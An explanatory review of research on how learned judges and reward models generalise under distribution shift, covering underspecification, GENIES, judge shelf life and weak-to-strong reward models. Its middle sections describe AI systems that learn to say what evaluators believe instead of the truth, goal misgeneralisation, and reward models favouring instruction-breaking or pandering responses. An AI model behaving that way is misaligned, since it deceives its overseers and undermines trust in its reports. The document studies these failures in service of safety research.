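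The stress test measured whether the models used gender as a shortcut. The researchers wrote simple sentences, such as one about someone walking, in three versions whose subject was a man, a woman or a member of some profession. For each profession, they calculated

gap = s(woman, profession) − s(man, profession)

where s is the model's similarity score for the two versions of the sentence. A model that makes no association between gender and the profession has an expected gap of zero. Across professions, the correlation between these gaps and the actual percentage of women in each job ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. Held-out accuracy gave little indication of which models these were, with a rank correlation of only 0.21. The correlation with employment figures shows how closely a model's gaps follow the real workforce and not how large they are, so the experiment doesn't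 establish how many similarity scores would be noticeably wrong.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned the same five copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. The researchers then used HANS, a stress test on which a model fails if it assumes that a second sentence follows from the first whenever they share most of the second sentence's words. The rank correlation between standard accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07. For sentences with spelling errors it was about 0.4, so the standard score had some predictive value there. Results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly related, so a developer who finds a model that avoids one shortcut has little reason to expect it to avoid the others.

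The medical experiments used models intended for clinics, including one that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned this model ten times and tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new photographs (287 against 3,712) would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic that checked either copy's stated confidence on the familiar cameras would not have known how far to trust it on the new one.

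A second medical model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 versions on data from 703,782 patients, using three network designs and five random seeds for each. On the standard test, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a 100-point scale. Hospitals tend to run routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who worry the staff, so the timing and selection of tests can predict kidney injury without measuring anything about the kidneys. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the versions did worse and their scores varied more. Two versions that differed only in their seed both changed some of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

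The models did not need to rely on the time of day to fit the hospital data. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamp did equally well on the standard data. This is evidence for underspecification rather than a structural failure, at least for this feature.

The evidence from a third medical model, which classifies skin conditions, is much weaker. The researchers compared how much ten copies varied in accuracy on each of four skin types. Chance could easily explain the variation for three of them, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.03. At least one of four such tests would give a p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time.

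Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. In the standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives the same early growth as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, since both come to 0.2 per day. But if nobody intervenes, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

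The same problem occurs in a linear model used in medical genetics. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so a developer picks one from each group to use as a feature. Researchers picked 1,000 different sets of variants this way and trained a model on each to predict eye pressure in a mainly British population. The models performed similarly on British test data but varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

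### Accuracy on the line

Other experiments found much more regularity. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks, from older methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's accuracy on data from a different distribution against its accuracy on data from the training distribution. For many pairs, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, so accuracy on the training distribution predicted accuracy on the other distribution very well.

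The table gives the share of variation that the line explains, R², for some of the pairs.

| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
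| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 with ordinary random noise | 0.44 |

The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, with a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model with 80% accuracy on familiar data has 72% on the new data, and one with 95% has 87.5%. Both lose accuracy, but their ranking doesn't change. Changing the network's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the same line.

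The clearest exception is Camelyon17, which tests models on detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained even after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model. A different split of the wildlife data was also an exception.

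They offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Suppose each of two classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points with d features, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their width by γ, and moves them some way in a random direction. Then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With thousands of features, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one direction a classifier uses, so the movement barely affects any of the classifiers.

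According to the theory, the line should fail if the clouds change shape as well as size, because some classifiers then lose more accuracy than others. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise in CIFAR-10 the same pattern of variation as the photographs, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The line can also fail if pretraining data contain information about the shift, or if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the model. Selecting responses by a judge's own score is close to this last case.

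### Averages and individual errors

These findings disagree partly because they cover different ranges of models. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were equally good on familiar data. Suppose accuracy on new data has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across a varied collection of models. Ignoring the probit transformation, a line that explains 99% of the variance still leaves a standard deviation of about 2 points around the line (20 × √0.01). In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, 50 copies of an image network had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The 2.4-point spread is compatible with a line that fits a varied collection of models very closely.

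The spread between training runs is sometimes only slightly wider on new data. In the WILDS collection, Koh and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 2.6% out of distribution and 2.0% in distribution, with two datasets left out. Training data from several groups may rule out some shortcuts, since a feature that predicts quality at one school may not predict it at another. But Camelyon17 is also a WILDS dataset, so a modest average can hide a large spread on one task.

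Individual errors can be unpredictable even when average accuracy is predictable. The same 50 image networks averaged 25.9% accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet two of the networks gave different answers on 50.9% of the pictures on average, compared with 16.0% on ordinary test photographs. The 50.9% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the networks were wrong about three quarters of the time and two wrong answers can differ. When a judge only passes or fails essays, every disagreement between two copies means that one of them is wrong. If two copies are each right about 90% of a set of newspaper columns, they might disagree on none of the columns or on as many as 20%, so a columnist's grade may depend on which copy the school uses.

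Researchers can sometimes predict individual errors from a model's internal workings. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested this on ten changes to the inputs of language models. One change, adding typing errors to a task, lowered accuracy from 96% to 80%. Predictions of which answers would be right stayed more accurate when they used internal features that help cause the answer. One such method did best on eight of the ten changes. The tasks' answers were easy to check, however, and the method would be harder to validate on essay grades.

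The line's slope and position depend on the shift, so a developer needs labelled cases from the new distribution, or from a similar shift, before using the line to make predictions. The loss of accuracy can also vary widely between datasets. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read an LLM's internal signals to flag malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate in distribution but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper attributes this to the probes having learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness, which would make it a case of shortcut learning.

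*Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the 29 datasets, compared with 0.01 across random splits, and which dataset was left out mattered far more than the design of the probe. Part of that spread may reflect a badly placed cut-off, because 22 of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless requests. A probe that flags too readily would do very well on the malicious ones and very badly on the harmless ones.

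*Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tabular data, uses R² to check whether a line fits the data before relying on it. It also plots a score that weights every class equally, because plain accuracy can be insensitive to a failure when class proportions also change.

Agreement between models can help estimate their accuracy on new data when labels are missing. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), one method's agreement-based estimates had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.926 on artistic versions of ImageNet classes and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images, even though the models were poorly calibrated on both. Such estimates could be misleading for judges, because models that share a shortcut will agree even when they are all wrong.

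### What is right and what the rater would say

One difficulty arises only when people supply the labels. Suppose a history teacher marks down essays that contain invented quotations, and the training essays cover a period the teacher knows well enough to catch every invention. A model could learn to penalise all invented quotations, or only those this teacher would recognise as invented. Both rules fit the grades equally well. They can give different grades when pupils write about a period the teacher doesn't know, and the teacher's own grades can no longer show which rule is right.

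Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyse this problem mathematically. A variable is latent for people who cannot observe it directly. For example, the origin of a quotation may be latent for the teacher. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including those about variables that are latent for the people asking.

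In their model, Y is the true answer to a question, D is the system's answer, and E is the answer that an evaluator believes to be correct. The system receives a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the answer the system itself considers most probable, which means that

Pr_A(Y = D | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y | observations) for every possible answer y

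where Pr_A is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. Honesty and truthfulness can come apart. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will occasionally make an honest call that is false.

A system is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe. With these definitions, Friedl and colleagues prove two results about what training can produce:

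- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable true answer.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems.

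The proof of the second result resembles the essay example. One reward function rewards the answer most likely to be true, and another rewards matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers receive the highest reward under both. A system that maximizes the second reward everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training, so a strategy that could return any optimal system could return that one.

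This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. Their abstract makes the broader claim that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest system with certainty. Actual training favours some rules over others even when the feedback doesn't distinguish them. An LLM trained on a great deal of history may learn "penalise invented quotations" more easily than it learns what one teacher knows. The opposite could also happen, particularly if raters' blind spots are simple and common. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish whether training usually produces honest judges.

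The result about learnable mistakes requires perfect optimisation, though it doesn't depend on indifference. Suppose the teacher never checks footnotes, and 1% of the training essays contain false footnotes that a model could detect. A model that marks those essays correctly disagrees with the teacher on only that 1%, so with a tolerance of ε = 0.01 it belongs to the near-optimal set, alongside the model that copies the teacher's mistakes. Training favours copying more strongly as the share of essays on which the teacher is predictably wrong increases.

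Random errors do less damage than systematic ones. If a tired teacher sometimes grades too high and sometimes too low, with no pattern the model can detect, the best prediction of the teacher's grade may still be the correct grade. Disagreement between raters is therefore not in itself a reason to expect dishonest judges. A shared habit, such as overrating confident prose, is a better reason.

Another assumption is that the developers and the system use the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This is reasonable for quotations, which are either real or invented. It is less clearly reasonable for an overall grade, because considered opinion determines the right answer and there may be no further fact for the system to know. The distinction between Y and E is still somewhat useful if Y is the verdict of several experts with plenty of time and E is the verdict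 of one rater in a hurry. If the experts would still disagree, it is unclear what an honest grade would be.

The same kind of failure occurs in systems that act as well as judge. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. It therefore counts as near-optimal whenever α ≤ ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall. They propose training on whichever mazes cause the greatest shortfall,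 which would make mazes with cheese elsewhere common, and they prove that sufficiently good training of this kind prevents the failure.

Their remedy assumes that the reward is reliable in the mazes where the goals conflict. A school could apply the same idea to length, because any careful teacher can grade a short, well-argued essay. With invented quotations, the teacher misgrades the essays that would separate the rules, so adding more of them with the teacher's grades would train the model to imitate the teacher. A specialist in the period could grade some of them correctly, but only within the limits of the specialist's own knowledge.

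## Experiments that train a judge on one distribution and test it on another

Since people can't label every case reliably, developers could train a judge on the cases that people label with confidence and rely on it to generalise to the rest. They can't check its answers on cases that nobody can judge. As a stand-in for those cases, researchers train a judge on one set of cases and test it on a different set whose right answers they already know.

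Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare these experiments to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. They argue that a reward model trained on simple maths questions is more likely to work on problems too hard for people to evaluate if it also works on university-level questions. Such tests help only if judges fail on the test questions for the same reasons they would fail on the problems people can't evaluate.

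### Sixty-nine shifts for one reward model

GENIES contains 69 shifts in eight categories, each with a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. Every example contains an instruction and two responses, and the reward model should give the higher score to the response that follows the instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time. The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Clymer and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score, then fine-tuned the model on about 650 source examples.

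| Category | Example of a source | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history questions |
| Quality | Pairs of poor responses | Pairs of better responses |
| Difficulty | Easy pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | Hard pattern puzzles |
| Pretraining similarity | Ordinary Python | Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | Instructions in English | Instructions in Spanish |
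| Context | Maths problems | Stories about a character who is good at maths |
| Unwanted personas | General instructions and exam questions | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | Pairs in which the better response is shorter | Pairs in which the better response is longer |

The unwanted persona and spurious cue stress tests are each designed to expose a particular wrong rule the judge may have learned. The other six categories use target data that differs greatly from the source data but don't test for a specific mistake.

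Most of the datasets have clear right answers. ChatGPT wrote many of the inferior responses. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels on average. The exception was the dataset closest to a judgement task, where the goal is to pick which of two Reddit comments received more upvotes. The student agreed with only 14 of 23 labels there.

Some transfers between apparently unrelated subjects worked well. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to 84% of US history questions, though the paper gives the figure as 90% elsewhere. Results were more mixed for easy-to-hard generalisation, where a judge trains on easy cases and is tested on hard ones. Training on easy pattern puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones, but after training on easy programming problems, the model did slightly worse on hard ones than a simple rule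 that involved no fine-tuning.

A low score on a target dataset can mean that the model learned the wrong rule, or that it lacks the ability to judge such cases at all. A model that has read little Spanish will judge Spanish answers badly whatever rule it has learned. To separate these causes, Clymer and colleagues define

elicitation = S / T

where S is the target accuracy of a model trained on the source dataset, and T is the accuracy of the same model after training on examples of the target task. For instance, one target dataset consists of science questions whose instructions ask for a wrong answer. LLaMA-30B scored 42.4% on it after training on Python and 95.2% after training on such questions directly, so its elicitation was 42.4 / 95.2, or 45%.

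The ratio is easy to misread because it includes correct answers from guessing. A coin flip on the same questions would have an elicitation of 50 / 95.2, or 53%. T can also overstate what the model could do before training on the target task, since that training may teach it a new skill. The smaller LLaMA-7B reached 99% on a set of hard logic puzzles after fine-tuning on them, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning taught it to solve them.

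### Responses that resemble internet text

Models that transferred well between subjects did much worse on most of the stress tests. In one simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. On prompts like this, the reward models often gave the higher score to responses that broke the instruction to collect the offered reward. The table gives accuracy for some combinations of source and stress test. The low-perplexity column is for a rule that needs no fine-tuning.

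| Trained on | Stress test | Reward model | Low-perplexity rule | After training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| US history | Instructions that call for an unhelpful response | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Maths | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
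| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Pairs in which one response panders to the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The rule uses the original LLaMA-30B to calculate the average log probability of the words or word fragments in each response, given the instruction, and picks the response with the higher average, which is the one with lower perplexity. If the averages are −1.2 and −2.0, the perplexities are e^1.2, about 3.3, and e^2.0, about 7.4, so the rule picks the first response. This amounts to choosing the response that looks more like the model's pretraining text.

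Across the 69 shifts, the rule's accuracy on a target dataset correlated at 0.7 with the fine-tuned reward model's accuracy. The two also made many of the same mistakes. They chose the same response in 70% of target examples, while the reward model was right in only 66%. The fine-tuned LLaMA-30B therefore picked the response that was more likely as text more often than it picked the one that followed the instruction.

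Low perplexity may have been a proxy for correctness in the training data. Wrong answers tend to be harder to predict because there are more ways to be wrong than right. On the source datasets for the six broad categories, choosing the response with lower perplexity was correct 78% of the time. A model that learned this rule would do well on US history but badly wherever the correct response is unusual.

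Clymer and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to judge responses by their perplexity, and came to doubt it. If it had, the model and a perplexity rule should share more mistakes when the rule works better on the source data, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). They also trained on datasets where the likelier response is usually the wrong one. If the model were using perplexity as a proxy, it would then favour unlikely responses and the correlation across targets would turn negative, but the correlation disappeared instead. Lack of ability doesn't explain the shared mistakes either, because training on the target task brought accuracy close to 100% on most datasets.

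They suggest that during fine-tuning, models more readily learn features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. The reward model would then resemble the low-perplexity rule without using perplexity. They say the evidence for this is weak. If they are right, pretraining helps determine which of the near-optimal rules a judge learns, and developers may be able to predict some of a judge's mistakes before they fine-tune it.

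### Fifteen hard shifts and a few contrary examples

For the GENIES benchmark, Clymer and colleagues chose 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning had done badly, so the results describe difficult cases rather than typical ones. They compared methods by differential elicitation, (S − Z) / T, where Z is the accuracy of the low-perplexity rule. In the Python example above, this is (42.4 − 18.4) / 95.2, or 25%. Averaged over the 15 shifts, perfect use of the model's abilities would have scored about 48%, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%.

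The best method, Mass Mean Shift, reached 12%. It leaves the language model unchanged and averages its internal signals separately for good and bad responses to the source instructions. It then selects whichever new response lies further along the direction from the bad average to the good one. Mass Mean Shift was less accurate than fine-tuning when the training and test data came from the same distribution (86% against 94%) but more accurate under shift. It was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

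In one of the 15, the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in testing. The reported figures imply that the fine-tuned model was wrong on nearly every test pair, which is far worse than random guessing or Mass Mean Shift.

In most of the shifts that Clymer and colleagues tried, including the one to pairs that test for pandering, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with labelled examples from the target changed the outcome completely. This supports the idea that one well-chosen essay can be more useful for training than thousands of ordinary ones. Length was an exception, because the model kept preferring short responses even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that rule. Its training loss still fell almost to zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions and kept the rule for everything else. A school that added a few short, well-argued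 essays to its training set would therefore need to test the model on other essays of the same kind to see whether the additions had worked.

### Answers from newer models

GENIES mostly changes what the instructions ask for. A deployed judge must also handle changes in the generator, because developers keep releasing new language models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of change by drawing questions and responses from separate distributions.

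The main dataset was DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. Each generator answered every problem 20 times. The generators fell into two groups. The weak ones, mostly older models, solved between 17% and 26% of the problems, and the strong ones solved between 42% and 50%. Singh and colleagues then built pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator, so that a judge couldn't learn to favour a particular model's style. The weak and strong sets used the same problems.

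Three LLM judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) were fine-tuned on explanations and verdicts from GPT-4o. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate the correct verdicts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make correct verdicts more probable relative to incorrect ones. A third recipe combines the two.

Consistent accuracy is the share of questions on which a judge picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation. Independent random guesses would score 25%. The following figures are for the combined recipe on questions the judges had not seen in training.

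| Judge | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Let Acc_strong(J_weak) be the accuracy on strong generators' answers of a judge trained on weak generators' answers, and so on for the other combinations. Two of the measures that Singh and colleagues define are

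FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is the change in a judge's accuracy when it judges answers from new generators instead of old ones, and RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained by retraining it on the new generators' answers. For Mistral 24B in the table, FutureProof is 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 points and RefreshAdvantage is 71.1 − 65.2 = 5.9 points.

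FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of judge and recipe, averaging −3.6 points. But the untrained versions of the three judges also did worse on strong generators' answers, by an average of 3.5 points. They had not been fine-tuned on either kind of answer, so a mismatch with the fine-tuning data can't explain their drop. Strong generators' answers are probably harder to judge, perhaps because the mistakes in them are subtler. The comparison is rough because the untrained judges were much less accurate to begin with, but it suggests that FutureProof largely measures this difference in difficulty.

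RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem by comparing two judges on the same answers. It was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 4.1 points, so training on outdated answers does make judges perform worse. The gain from retraining depended on the recipe, ranging from 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT alone and from 4.0 to 7.6 with the combined recipe.

The opposite mismatch lowered scores less. Judges trained on strong generators' answers and tested on weak generators' answers scored an average of 1.1 points below judges trained on weak generators' answers, and in three of the nine combinations they scored higher. Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can usually replace the old one, even for old generators. The conclusion holds least well for Mistral 24B, their largest judge, which lost 1.6 to 2.9 points depending on the recipe.

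They repeated the experiment with two of the judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields including law, psychology and philosophy. FutureProof averaged −0.9 points and RefreshAdvantage averaged 2.7. Judges trained on strong answers did slightly better than the others on weak answers too.

Continuing to train an old judge on new answers takes less compute than training a new judge, but it closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two. With DPO on the maths problems, one extra pass over strong generators' answers raised Mistral 24B's accuracy on such answers from 65.4% to 66.1%, while a judge trained on them from the start scored 69.7%. Singh and colleagues describe the remaining gap in their discussion as close to zero for Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, but their accuracy table shows a gap of about 4 points for each.

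### Questions the judge has not seen

In the same study, new questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than a change of generator did. Singh and colleagues kept the generators used in training and compared accuracy on new answers to the judge's training questions with accuracy on answers to questions it had never seen. On the maths problems, accuracy was about 5 points lower on average for unseen questions. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral 24B trained with the combined recipe, and accuracy rose in only one of the 18 comparisons, and only slightly. On MMLU-Pro the average drop was about 3 points.

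The untrained judges' accuracy on the two sets of maths questions differed by only 0.3 points on average, so the unseen questions were not noticeably harder. The trained judges' drop in accuracy must therefore come from what they learned in training.

It is less clear that the loss reflects a failure to generalise. A judge that has trained on a problem may have memorised the answer and may only check whether new responses contain it. It would then do better on familiar questions even if it were poor at assessing reasoning. Either way, a developer who tests a judge on new responses to old questions will overestimate its accuracy on new ones. The same may be true of essay scorers tested on essays that answer the same questions as their training essays, though the effect could be smaller because essay questions have no single correct answer to memorise.

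Since every problem had a known answer, Singh and colleagues could measure accuracy exactly. They instructed the judges to consider only correctness, not style or length. When the standard is people's opinions, a judge has no final answer to check and may depend more on proxy features, so these losses may not match those on essays or chatbot conversations.

### Labels from a weaker model

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tested reward models on datasets much closer to judgement tasks. It studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher model's labels. The teacher stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are.

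The researchers used two pairs of models: Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 8B. They divided each training set in half. The teacher trained on the original labels for one half, then labelled the other half with probabilities for the student to learn from. If the teacher gave a 70% chance that people would prefer response A, the student's loss on that pair was lowest when it also gave 70%. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would copy every mistake, so a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to copy some of them.

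Three of the datasets concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Le and colleagues trained models on only one dataset at a time and tested them on all three in the same group. With six datasets and two pairs of models, this gives 12 tests on familiar data and 24 on unfamiliar data.

Let A_m(S, T) be the accuracy of a student trained on source S and tested on target T, and A_w(S, T) the accuracy of its teacher. The study uses three measures:

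- Raw gain = A_m(S, S) − A_w(S, S), the student's advantage over its teacher on familiar data.
- OOD gain = A_m(S, T) − A_w(S, T), its advantage on an unfamiliar dataset.
- Net transfer score = OOD gain − max(0, A_w(S, S) − A_m(S, S)), which subtracts any loss on familiar data from the OOD gain.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models that used HelpSteer3 as their source, with a comparison in the last row.

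| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B teacher | 74.03% | 52.96% | 63.89% |
| 8B student, plain training | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| 8B student, SEAM | 58.36% | 62.91% | 70.14% |
| 8B student, ANCHOR | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |
| 8B model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |
| 8B model, original labels of the test dataset | 79.34% | 72.64% | 77.31% |

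The net transfer score is useful because it counts losses that the OOD gain leaves out. In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes out reasons and the weak model then picks the label. SEAM had a large OOD gain on Anthropic Helpful, 62.91 − 52.96 = 9.95 points, but its student fell 15.67 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72.

Le and colleagues conclude that students can do well on familiar data while failing to transfer, but their accuracy tables support a milder conclusion. With plain training, the student matched or beat its teacher in 23 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets and trailed by only 0.04 points in the other. The average OOD gain was 2.4 points, twice the average raw gain of 1.2. Students kept their advantage over their teachers, but their absolute accuracy on the new dataset was often poor, as with the 54.42% on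 Anthropic Helpful, which is not much better than guessing.

Most of that shortfall came from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels. The 8B model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels reached 72.64%, 18.2 points better than the student. An 8B model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached 60.98%, so 11.7 of the 18.2 points would have remained without a weak teacher. Across all 24 tests, the average shortfall was 6.4 points, of which 5.2 came from the change of dataset and 1.2 from the weak labels.

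The average shortfall was 9.7 points for the helpfulness datasets but only 3.0 for the harmlessness datasets. Models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. With original labels, for example, the Llama model scored 96.5% after training on RAIL and 89.3% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF. The reason is unclear.

The helpfulness datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or word fragments) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3's labels come from several human annotators who graded how strongly they preferred a response, whereas UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect concept shift, meaning that the labellers would have disagreed about the same pair of responses. In that case, a judge could lose accuracy on another dataset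 even if it applied HelpSteer3's standards correctly. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these causes.

### A remedy and where it fails

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset damages general features that the student acquired in pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student for moving too far from its original state:

total loss = loss on the teacher's labels + λ × distance from the pretrained model

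The distance is the average squared difference between the student's last-layer activations and those of an unchanged copy of the pretrained model as both read the responses. The constant λ controls the strength of the penalty, and Le and colleagues set it to 0.0001. Larger values made it harder for the student to learn the task.

ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points. The part due to weak labels fell from 1.15 to 0.23 points. The other 5.22 points are due to the change of dataset, and by definition, improving how the student learns from weak labels can't reduce them. Plain training was more accurate than ANCHOR in 7 of the 24 tests, although some of those differences are too small to mean much.

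The clearest failure occurred when the Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The teacher and the student with plain training both scored 59.4%, while the student with ANCHOR scored 56.8%. Changing the penalty's strength or applying it to middle layers did no better. Better labels would not have solved the problem either, since the 8B model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.4%, below the much smaller teacher.

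The results fit the idea that preserving pretrained features helps, but they don't establish that damage to those features causes the losses. The students that stayed closest to the pretrained model were not the best. Also, with HelpSteer3 as the source, a penalty on weight changes transferred better to UltraFeedback than ANCHOR did, though it did worse on Anthropic Helpful.

### Mild and severe shifts

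Random guessing scores 50% in Clymer's and Le's pairwise tests but 25% on Singh's consistent accuracy, so a loss of 5 points doesn't mean the same thing in all three studies. The differences between kinds of shift are still large enough for a rough ranking.

Changes of subject and of generator often had mild effects. A model trained on Python could judge history answers, and training on outdated generators lowered scores by about 4 points on maths and by less on general questions. Changes in the labellers' standards had larger effects, at least for helpfulness, where the average shortfall was nearly 10 points. The most severe shifts reversed the relationship between quality and some easily learned feature. For example, a judge that has learned to prefer short responses chooses the wrong response almost every time when longer ones become better.

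This ranking has little to do with how different the inputs look. The shift from Python problems to history questions is obvious from the text alone, so its OOD score would be close to 1. If calculated from the responses without their labels, the score would be lower for the shift from pairs in which the shorter response is better to pairs in which the longer one is. Yet the judge transferred well in the first case and failed almost completely in the second. Measures of unfamiliarity based only on inputs can therefore miss the most damaging shifts.

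Pretraining helps to explain why, because LLaMA-30B's pretraining data included a great deal of history, even though the 650 Python examples contained none. Fine-tuning only had to teach the model which features to reward among those it could already detect. A subject is unfamiliar to such a judge only if it is rare in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. The preference datasets in Le's study are public, so the newer base models may already have been trained on some of them before the experiment.

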